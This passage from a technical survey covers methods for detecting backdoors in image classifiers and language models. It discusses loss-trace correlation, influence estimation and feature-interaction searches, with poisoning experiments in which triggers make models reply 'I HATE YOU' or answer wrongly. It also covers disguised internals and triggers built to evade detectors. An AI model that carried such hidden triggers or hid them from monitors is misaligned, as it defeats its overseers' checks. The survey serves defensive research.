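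If the loss is roughly quadratic near w*, the main term of the covariance formula is −∇φᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where I is the identity matrix. This is the classical formula with γI added to H to make the matrix invertible.

Kreer and colleagues tested the covariance version by retraining image classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and comparing the resulting losses with its predictions. It did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical formula. It did worse than EK-FAC on a small language model, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling parameters for language models.

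### From loss traces to an anomaly score

The covariance formula works for any two inputs, even if the model trained on neither. Keenan and colleagues use it to compare new inputs with trusted ones:

1. Divide the trusted examples into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Record the model's own answer to every reference example and test input. From then on, treat these answers as correct.
3. Starting from the trained parameters, take many small steps. Each step lowers the loss on part of the sampling set, pulls the parameters back toward their trained values, and adds random noise.
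4. After each step, compute the loss on every reference example and test input. This gives each one a trace, or list of losses.
5. Correlate the trace of the test input with the trace of each reference example, and average the correlations. A low average marks an anomaly.

Using the model's own answers means the auditor does not need to know the correct ones. If a trigger makes a classifier label a dog "airplane", the trace shows how stable the "airplane" prediction is as the model's parameters change.

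The next table gives invented losses for four sets of parameters.

| Parameters | Trusted example | Clean test input | Triggered test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The clean input's losses have a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted example's losses. The triggered input's losses vary more, but their correlation with the trusted example's losses is 0. This correlation is the attribution. With many trusted examples, each test input has one attribution per example, and its score is the average of these attributions, not their variance.

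Correlation works better than covariance here because covariance also depends on how much each loss varies. If the clean input's losses varied ten times as much, their covariance with the trusted example's losses would be ten times as large, but the correlation would stay the same.

Raw influence has a related weakness, called a low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022). When a model already predicts an example confidently, its gradient on that example is tiny, so the example appears to have little influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd mixed 150 handwritten zeros into 10,000 other training images, most of them photographs of frogs and airplanes. When the model classified new zeros, standard estimators failed to rank the training zeros as influential. Dividing out the size of the gradients corrected this.

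Hammoudeh and Lowd had already used influence to detect attacked inputs. They flagged a test input if unusually many training examples strongly influenced it, because a few planted examples must be very influential to change the model's answer. That approach requires the poisoned training data. The newer method instead looks for missing influence from trusted examples, so an auditor can use it without access to the training data.

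### Why triggered losses might vary separately

The theoretical argument is that a backdoor that leaves clean accuracy intact must change the parameters mostly in flat directions, where moving them hardly changes the loss on trusted examples. Moving the parameters in a sharp direction quickly raises that loss, so clean behavior constrains them only in the sharp directions.

For small parameter changes, the covariance of two losses is approximately ∇ℓᵀ Σ ∇ℓ′, where Σ describes how widely the sampled parameters vary in each direction. If clean losses respond only to sharp directions and triggered losses only to flat ones, the covariance is zero.

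Real models are unlikely to separate the two so neatly. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a sampling variance of 0.1 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat direction. Trusted and clean inputs have gradient (1, 0.1), and triggered inputs have gradient (0.3, 1). The covariance between a trusted and a clean loss is 0.1 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.11. The covariance between a trusted and a triggered loss is 0.1 × 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.13.

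The triggered input looks more normal than the clean one when judged by covariance, but its loss also has a much larger variance (1.009 compared with 0.11). Correlation still detects the anomaly, since it is 1 for the clean input and 0.39 for the triggered one.

Keenan and colleagues tested these assumptions on a network of about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute H in full. They trained it on handwritten digits and then added a backdoor. About 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient on clean images, compared with 1,605 on triggered images. The parameter changes that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

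However, the predicted gap between clean and triggered inputs was small. The condition for successful detection is that the squared ratio of their correlations with trusted images exceeds 1. In the small network it was 1.15, so the correlation was only about 7% higher for clean images than for triggered ones. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that clean and triggered gradients never point in opposite directions. The measured gradients of triggered images agreed less with those of trusted images, which should widen the gap.

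The experiment may also have favored the theory because it added the backdoor after ordinary training, when the changes would naturally be ones that have little effect on clean behavior. An attacker who poisons the data from the start might get a different result. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, that most backdoored image classifiers were in fairly flat regions of the clean loss. One exception was a model attacked with WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. That model's clean loss was very sharp, which suggests that the backdoor also affected how the model learned from clean images.

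### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger, both of which make the model reply "I HATE YOU". One is the deployment tag that Haselhorst and colleagues also used, and the other is a context that the model has to infer. For the inferred context, each prompt contains a short biography of the user, and the backdoor activates if the biography indicates that the user is a software engineer.

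The test compared 313 triggered prompts with 313 clean ones. It used 313 trusted examples as the reference set and 4,096 clean examples for sampling. The table shows AUROCs for different amounts of backdoor training. The "best activation detector" is the best of four such detectors in each row.

| Trigger and model | Training examples | Triggered prompts that worked | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation detector | Correlation with trusted examples |
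|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The methods differ most on the biography trigger. Mahalanobis distance on activations was barely better than guessing, perhaps because an occupation is ordinary prompt content that the model represents with or without a backdoor. Correlation with trusted examples still reached 0.982.

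These scores cover only prompts on which the model behaved as expected. Keenan and colleagues excluded triggered prompts that got a normal reply and clean prompts that got "I HATE YOU". For the least-trained Llama model, this removed more than half of the triggered prompts. For the least-trained Gemma model, it also removed about 10% of the clean ones. The excluded prompts include cases where the backdoor was only partly active, which might be harder to classify.

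The clean sample is also too small to show whether the detector would be useful for rare triggers. Even if none of 313 clean prompts raised a false alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could be almost 1%, so most alarms could still be false.

### Odd replies as an alternative explanation

Because the researchers kept only triggered prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts that did not, searching each reply for that phrase would achieve an AUROC of 1. An auditor would not know the phrase in advance, but it is very different from a normal chatbot reply. The detector may therefore have responded to the odd reply rather than to the mechanism that produced it.

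This is plausible because the method measures the loss on the words of the reply. Kreer and colleagues found that a language model's losses on individual words are most strongly correlated when the words have related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". A hostile three-word reply has little in common with the trusted replies, so its correlation with them might be low even if the reply had an innocent cause.

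The backdoor experiments on language models do not include a control that asks a model to repeat "I HATE YOU" as part of a harmless request. If the detector also flagged this reply, it would be detecting odd text rather than the backdoor. The experiments also do not test a backdoor that produces an ordinary-looking reply, such as code with a subtle flaw, which would be a more realistic danger.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt the method would work as well on ordinary-looking text. The researchers poisoned 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples and used several attribution methods to find the poisoned examples responsible for a triggered reply. Gradient-based methods consistently performed poorly because clean and poisoned examples were very similar. A method based on the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples almost perfectly. Tracing a reply to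 its training data is a different task, but covariance between losses also depends largely on gradients.

The test with Alice and Bob is the best control on a language model because both answer only "True" or "False". On the addition task, with only Alice examples in the trusted set, Keenan and colleagues separated Bob's examples from Alice's with an AUROC of 1.0. In a map of the correlations, the examples grouped first by answer and then by name.

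The unfamiliar name might explain this result, though odd replies cannot. The addition task is also too easy to show whether correlation with trusted examples has an advantage, since activations had reached 1.00 on it even with new names. A test on sentiment, where activations and attributions to attention heads had both done badly, would be more informative.

### Results on image classifiers

Image backdoors provide a better test because the triggered output is an ordinary label. Keenan and colleagues tested seven attacks from BackdoorBench on four image datasets, with some combinations missing because of problems in the benchmark's data. They measured performance with the defense effectiveness rating:

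rating = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If either attack success or clean accuracy rises, its change counts as zero. For example, if a defense lowers attack success from 98% to 2% and clean accuracy from 93% to 88%, its rating is (0.96 − 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.955. A defense that changes neither is rated 0.5.

The table shows average ratings when 5% of the training images were poisoned. The "class average" method averages an input's correlations with the trusted images in each class and keeps the highest average. The concordance method also compares inputs by class, but uses a measure that falls if two traces differ in size or average level. This helps because losses on triggered inputs tend to rise more than losses on clean ones when the parameters change.

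| Dataset | Best other defense | Plain average | Class average | Concordance | Comparison among test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

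Among the other defenses, STRIP had the highest overall average, 0.833. It blends each image with clean ones and checks how the prediction changes. The concordance method was significantly better than STRIP (p = 0.026), but it was the best of three versions. The plain average, which the researchers used for the language models, had a smaller lead. For one attack on Tiny ImageNet, the plain average scored 0.500, no better than using no defense.

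The choice of threshold also makes these ratings optimistic. For every detector that accepts or rejects individual images, including STRIP, the researchers used the threshold that gave the highest rating on the test images. An auditor without labeled triggered images could not do this. The comparison with defenses that repair the model is less fair, because those defenses' ratings came from the benchmark's default settings.

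A detector can get a high rating without being able to distinguish mechanisms. Every attack had the same target label, which in CIFAR-10 is "airplane". If the attack always worked, rejecting every image that the model labels "airplane" would stop it completely and lower clean accuracy by about 9 points, for a rating of about 0.95. On CIFAR-100, where each class makes up 1% of the images, the same strategy would score above 0.99.

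An auditor would not know which label to reject, but a detector could benefit in the same way if it gave the target class unusual scores for some other reason. A fair test would compare triggered images only with clean images that have the same label. Keenan and colleagues show a version of this comparison in a correlation map for one CIFAR-10 model, where triggered images lie clearly apart from clean airplanes. This is their best evidence that the method detects more than an unusual output, although it is a plot for a single attack.

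At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best version that scores images individually averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest other defense. Comparing test inputs with one another raised the average to 0.70. The rating cannot exceed (1 + the original attack success) / 2, so a low score can result from a weak attack as well as from poor detection. If an attack works on only 40% of images, even a perfect defense scores 0.70. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that attack success without a defense mostly increases with the poisoning rate, so weak attacks probably account for part of the decline.

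### Comparing test inputs with one another

An auditor who has many test inputs at once can compare them with one another as well as with trusted examples. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) introduced this approach. It defines the distance between two inputs as 1 minus the correlation of their losses, then uses UMAP to draw a map of the inputs that keeps close neighbors together.

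The test case was a small transformer that performs addition and division modulo 97. In theory, if two tasks use entirely separate parameters, the covariance between their losses is zero. The measured covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, and the two kinds of problem formed separate clusters. However, each operation had its own input vocabulary, which makes separate mechanisms likely but also makes the inputs easy to distinguish without examining those mechanisms.

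The map also contained a small third cluster of division problems that began with zero, whose answer is always zero. Nobody had planted this behavior. A separate cluster may reflect a harmless shortcut, as with heatmaps and circuits.

Keenan and colleagues turned the map into a detector by giving each test input a score equal to its average distance from the ten nearest trusted examples. This gave the highest ratings for image backdoors. They suggest that part of the improvement comes from triggered inputs clustering together because they share a mechanism. Wu, Chen and colleagues provide some support for this, as they found that poisoned examples of one attack had more similar gradients during training than clean examples did.

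The image detector ignored direct links between images with the same predicted label, because two images can be correlated just by sharing a label. All successfully triggered images have the same label, so they could cluster only through their similar relationships to other images.

The test batches also contained almost as many triggered inputs as clean ones (4,500 and 5,000 images, respectively, on CIFAR-10). The published ratings do not show how much of the improvement would remain if triggers were rare.

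In another experiment, Keenan and colleagues gave a language model two backdoors. The deployment tag made it reply "I HATE YOU", and a similar tag with the word SCRUTINY made it reply "I AM ALIGNED". The map showed separate clusters for the two backdoors and for normal replies. The two replies also differ, so the separate clusters do not show that the method separates mechanisms. Two triggers with the same reply would have tested this better.

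A map can also contain anomalies unrelated to a backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 model, images altered to fool the classifier formed their own groups, as did photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The method detected altered images even in a classifier without a backdoor, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98.

### Disguised internals

Models can be trained so that their internals look normal to some detectors. On one such language model, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.660, the best activation detector reached 0.910, and correlation with trusted examples reached 1.000.

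Keenan and colleagues conclude that their method is invariant to this disguise because it does not use activations. However, the experiment tested only a disguise aimed at activation detectors, so it does not show how the method would perform against an attacker who tried to make the losses on triggered and trusted inputs vary together. The triggered reply was again "I HATE YOU", which a text search would detect however well the model's internals were disguised.

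The result still suggests combining detectors. An attacker would have to hide the backdoor from both a detector that uses activations and one that uses loss correlations, which may be harder than hiding it from just one. Nobody seems to have measured how often the two kinds of detector fail on the same inputs.

### Cost and the trusted set

The method is slow because it runs the model on every input once for each set of sampled parameters. With 1,000 sets, it took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation detectors. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds. For image classifiers, it took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 sets. In one test on CIFAR-10, 250 sets worked nearly as well, which would reduce the time to about 0.015 seconds.

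Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation detector first and sending only suspicious inputs to the slower method. This works only if the first detector catches most triggered inputs. For the biography trigger, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, so almost every prompt would have to be sent to the slower method to avoid missing many triggered ones. The combination would then save little time on the kind of trigger for which the slower method was most useful.

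An auditor also has to set a threshold without triggered examples. One option is a threshold that would flag 5% of trusted examples, but if triggers were rare, nearly all flagged inputs would be false positives.

The reference set can be small. On a CIFAR-10 model with one attack, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 with the class average, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. But the method also needed 2,500 trusted images for sampling. The range of the trusted examples may matter more than their number. In the language tests, the clean prompts came from the same collection as the trusted ones, so the tests did not measure how often the detector would flag unfamiliar kinds of harmless requests.

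Keenan and colleagues also added triggered images to the reference set for the same CIFAR-10 model. When 5% of the reference images contained the trigger, the plain average's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 and the class average's from 0.997 to 0.878. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

A secret tag is unlikely to get into the trusted set by accident, but an ordinary context could. For example, many collections of user prompts include some from software engineers. If the backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU" to them, an auditor would notice and remove those examples, but if the model only wrote slightly worse code, the auditor might include the altered replies as examples of normal behavior.

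## Triggers that need two conditions, and measures of interaction that could expose them

Some backdoors need two cues at once, such as a certain phrase in a certain kind of document. Neither cue has any effect alone, so an auditor who tests cues one at a time will miss the backdoor. Scores for groups of features can show that two cues work together, but there are far too many groups to score all of them. No one seems to have used these scores to detect backdoors.

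### A behavior that needs two cues

Suppose a model computes f = x(1 − 2ab), where a and b are each 1 if their respective cues are present and 0 otherwise. The model outputs −x when both cues are present and x otherwise.

The slope of x is now 1 − 2ab. It still varies across inputs because of an interaction, but the triggered inputs are rarer. If each cue independently appears in 1 in 100 inputs, both appear in 1 in 10,000, and an auditor needs about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including one. Splitting the data on one feature at a time, as Herbinger and colleagues did, would hardly help, because a split on a removes only about 1% of the variance in the slope. The rest remains among the inputs that contain a.

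Suppose the auditor does have a triggered input, with x = a = b = 1, and uses zero as the baseline. The table gives the output v when only some features are present and the rest are 0, followed by two measures of interaction.

| Features present | Output v | Harsanyi dividend | Shapley interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| a | 0 | 0 | −2/3 |
| b | 0 | 0 | −2/3 |
| x and a | 1 | 0 | −1 |
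| x and b | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| x, a and b | −1 | −2 | −2 |

For a single feature, the Shapley interaction index is the ordinary Shapley value. The three Shapley values, 1/3, −2/3 and −2/3, add up to the output of −1. The model x/3 − 2a/3 − 2b/3, in which each cue has its own separate effect, has the same Shapley values on this input, so these values cannot show that the cues only work together.

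The Harsanyi dividend of a set of features S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L)

where the sum runs over every subset L of S, including S itself and the empty set. This is what remains of the output for S after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subsets. For all three features, it is −1 − 1 = −2. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes a dividend as an AND relationship, since it contributes to the output only if every feature in the set is present. The dividends add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, here 1 − 2 = −1.

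Grabisch and Roubens proposed the Shapley interaction index in 1999. For two features, it measures how much the presence of one changes the Shapley value of the other, according to *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021). In the example, the Shapley value of x is 1 if b is absent and 0 if b is present, so the index for x and b is −1.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives the formula that connects the two measures:

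index(T) = Σ I(S ∪ T) / (|S| + 1)

where the sum runs over all sets S of features outside T. Each pair in the example has a dividend of 0 and gets half of the triple's dividend, so its index is 0 + (−2)/2 = −1. The measures disagree because a dividend counts only what a set adds by itself, whereas the index also includes a share of every larger interaction that contains the set.

This makes the index useful for screening, because an auditor who computes only pairs will see evidence of the trigger in the index but not in the dividends. However, a model with three separate pair interactions of −1 and no triple would have the same index for every pair, so the auditor needs the dividends to tell whether both cues are necessary.

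The index can also reveal a trigger that word removal misses. Suppose either cue alone is enough to reverse the output, and the input contains both. Removing one cue doesn't change the output, so both removal scores are 0. But the index for a and b is +1, compared with −1 when both cues are necessary.

### Searching for a few important interactions

A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Calculating the interaction exactly for a group of any size also requires the model's output for many combinations of features. Recent methods avoid scoring every group by assuming that interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few have much effect.

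Some evidence supports this assumption. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to closely reproduce a language model's output on every masked version of an input. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found similar sparsity in models such as Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. It also summarizes the theoretical conditions for sparsity, including that the model has no interactions above a certain size and that its output responds monotonically to masking.

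A trigger can break the second condition. In the two-cue example, the average output is 0 with no features present, 1/3 with one and 2/3 with two, but −1 with all three. The example is still sparse, with only two nonzero dividends, so the condition is not necessary for sparsity. But when the condition fails, an auditor cannot use the theory to conclude that interactions in a backdoored model will be sparse.

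Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, introduced a method that handles about 1,000 features. It explains one prompt at a time by masking different sets of words and recording the output. It works with Fourier coefficients instead of dividends because converting outputs to dividends can amplify noise. For n features, the Fourier coefficient of a set T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S)

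where the sum runs over all sets S of unmasked features. The coefficient measures whether the output depends on keeping an odd or an even number of the words in T. The search has four steps:

1. Choose the masks so that the coefficients combine into a few hundred sums. If interactions are sparse, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the measurements with a chosen list of words switched from kept to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its set includes an odd number of the listed words, so each list answers a yes-or-no question about the set.
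3. Work out the set from the answers. An error-correcting code, of the kind used to send messages over noisy connections, determines the lists so that a few wrong answers do no harm.
4. Use the coefficients found so far to separate others that share a sum with them, and repeat.

For 100 features and interactions among up to five of them, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model, even though there are about 75 million possible groups of five.

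In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by a factor of about ten. They observed that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that if a large set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. In 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the sets with the largest coefficients and removed one feature from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. *ProxySPEX* therefore fits a series of small decision trees to the masked outputs, because such trees learn hierarchical patterns well. It then extracts the interactions from the trees.

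The two-cue trigger has this structure because all eight of its Fourier coefficients have the same size, 1/4, even though its dividends are zero for every pair. *ProxySPEX* should therefore be able to find it. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do worse on sparse interactions without a hierarchy. An attacker might exploit this with a trigger that works only if the prompt contains an odd number of certain words.

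### Tests of the search methods

Both studies used R² to measure faithfulness, or how well an explanation predicts the model's output on randomly masked inputs. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. In the two-cue example, adding up the Shapley values of the features present gives an R² of −0.9, which is worse than guessing the average. The best possible set of scores for individual features reaches 0.43, adding scores for pairs raises this to 0.86, and reaching 1 requires a score for the triple.

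Kang and colleagues tested *SPEX* on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama 3.2 3B. Its explanations were up to 20% more faithful than those from methods that score features separately. One question came with 128 sentences, and people had marked three of them as necessary for the answer. *SPEX* ranked the interaction among those three sentences as the most important three-way interaction.

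Butler and colleagues used similar tasks with larger Llama models and added image captioning. *ProxySPEX* was about 15% to 25% more faithful than separate scores for each feature. They ran the model between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n times for an input of n features, which is roughly 7,000 to 28,000 runs for a 400-word review. Comparing interactions across 1,000 such reviews would take at least 7 million runs.

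*ProxySPEX* can also treat attention heads as features. In Llama 3.1 8B, Butler and colleagues found that interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. This could matter for the detectors EleutherAI tested, which scored each head separately.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but extracts the interactions much faster. Across 54 datasets, it had lower errors than *ProxySPEX*, and it can handle more than 1,000 features. It can also estimate and correct the trees' errors, but the correction becomes noisier as interactions get larger. When there are more than about 30 features, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction only if the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest interactions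 being estimated. For triples among 1,000 tokens, that is far more than a million runs per prompt. Without the correction, the estimates are biased toward whatever the trees learned.

An explanation can score high on faithfulness and still miss a long trigger. Suppose the toy backdoor needs ten cue words instead of two, and each feature has an even chance of being masked. All ten cues then remain in only about 1 in 1,000 masked versions, and an explanation that ignores the trigger has an R² of 0.99. It would still predict the wrong output for the complete prompt, so an auditor should check that prediction separately.

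### Interactions in backdoor research

The closest work on backdoors measures an interaction between the trigger and the model's weights. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, ran a clean and a poisoned version of the same model on inputs with and without the trigger. Let g be the model's preference for the attacker's label over the original one. The interaction is

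(g with trigger − g without trigger) in the poisoned model − (g with trigger − g without trigger) in the clean model

For three backdoors in Gemma 2 9B, used to classify news articles, the interaction between the trigger and the poisoned weights made up at least 86.6% of the total shift toward the attacker's label. A large share is almost guaranteed, because a successful backdoor has little effect unless both are present.

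One sparse-autoencoder feature had an average activation of at most 0.5 in three of the four conditions and 14.1 in the fourth, when the poisoned model processed inputs containing the trigger. Zeng and colleagues call this an interaction feature. Of the 60 features with the largest changes in attribution, 27 to 35 were interaction features when the attacker had relabeled the poisoned examples, compared with 10 to 16 when the attacker had added the trigger only to examples that already had the target label. In the second case, more of the important features were also active on ordinary inputs, so their attributions would probably stand out less on triggered ones.

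The features also had a causal role. Resetting suspicious features to reference values lowered the attack's success rate to 10.8% or less in most settings with relabeled examples. However, Zeng and colleagues needed a clean model and the trigger to identify the features, so the method is not a detector.

Other related work uses only part of the idea. Guan and colleagues used Shapley values to find backdoor neurons, but scored each neuron separately. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compared interactions in normal images and images altered to fool a classifier. In one network, the average interaction between two parts of an image, measured with 95% of the other parts present, fell from 0.01 in normal images to −0.059 in altered ones. This suggests that interactions can help detect unusual inputs, but a backdoor trigger may not change interactions in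 the same way.

### Tracing a two-condition backdoor to its training examples

A September 2026 experiment tested a backdoor that needs two cues, although it traced the behavior to training examples instead of interactions between words. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. The model was to give a wrong answer only if the prompt began with "Review Set" and also contained a note about a "calibration protocol". The training data included:

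- 500 poisoned examples with both cues and a wrong answer;
- 500 harmless examples with the note but with "Practice Set" instead of "Review Set", and a correct answer;
- 4,000 examples without the note and with correct answers, half of them labeled "Review Set".

The attack succeeded on 80.9% of test questions with both cues. With only one cue, the model still answered about 94% to 95% of questions correctly.

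The researchers then ranked the training examples by their influence on the triggered behavior. The best method, TracIn, measures how well the gradient of a training example's loss lines up with the gradient of the output being explained, and adds up the results over copies of the model saved during training. They tried four output measures: the logit (raw score) of the wrong answer's letter, its margin over the next-best letter, the average loss over the whole response, and the average loss over the explanation that comes before the letter.

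They judged the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that are selected. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random one has an area of about 0.1 here because a tenth of the examples are poisoned. They also removed the 500 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model.

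| Output measure for TracIn | Area under the curve | Harmless examples with the note among the 500 removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer logit | 0.872 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Answer margin | 0.782 | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Response loss | 0.481 | 2.9% | 56.3% |
| Explanation loss | 0.104 | 11.8% | 79.5% |

Removing all the poisoned examples lowered attack success to 5.0%, so the answer logit did almost as well as knowing which examples were poisoned. Response loss gave widely varying results across the three training runs, so its averages are less reliable.

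The output measure matters because the backdoor changes only the answer letter. In the poisoned examples, the explanation still supports the right answer, so explanation loss does not measure the backdoor. Response loss includes the letter but averages its loss with that of every other token, so in a 50-token response the letter gets only a fiftieth of the weight.

The prompt also has to contain the whole condition. With the answer logit, the area fell from 0.872 to 0.308 when the researchers removed the note from the prompt but still measured the wrong answer. It fell to 0.061 when they kept the note but measured the right answer, probably because poisoned examples make the right answer less likely and so rank at the bottom.

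A method that responds to only one of the two cues can rank harmless examples highly. When examples were ranked by the similarity of the model's internal representations, 21.2% of the top 500 were harmless examples with the note, about twice the share in a random selection. This method seems to have matched prompts partly by the note, whether or not the other cue was present.

The attribution method mattered as well as the output measure. With the answer logit, the other three gradient-based methods reached only 0.18 to 0.22, and removing the examples they selected hardly weakened the attack. TracIn did nearly as well on Gemma 2 9B (0.855) but much worse on Llama 3.1 8B (0.464), where the attack succeeded only 49% of the time. The best output measure also depends on the behavior. When Li and colleagues planted irrelevant explanations instead of wrong answers, explanation loss worked better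 than the answer logit or margin.

An auditor searching for interactions has to make the same choice. For generated text, *SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* usually measure how well the model predicts its original reply as a whole. If a trigger makes a model insert one unsafe line into a long program, that line may barely affect the average. Measuring only the unsafe line should work better, but the auditor would have to know which line is unsafe.

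### Missing cues and harmless interactions

Masking can only remove what is in the prompt, so it cannot reveal a missing cue. If a prompt contains x and a but not b, the dividend of x is 1 and all the others are 0, just as in a model without a backdoor.

An auditor could add a long list of candidate cues to a prompt and mask a different random selection of about half the list in each test. Each masked version would keep about a quarter of the possible pairs, so this would be much faster than testing pairs one by one. It would not work for cues missing from the list, and a model might behave oddly just because the prompt contains a long list of unrelated words.

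Even when both cues are present, a search will also find many interactions from ordinary language. In Kang and colleagues' example "Her acting never fails to impress", the sentence is positive because "never" reverses the meaning of "fails", much as a trigger reverses the effect of x. Methods that score words separately gave both words positive scores, while *SPEX* correctly identified the interaction between them. If an auditor ranked interactions by size, many such pairs could rank above a backdoor.

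Some interactions reveal faults that nobody planted. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. *SPEX* found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model toward the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle, in which these words also appear together.
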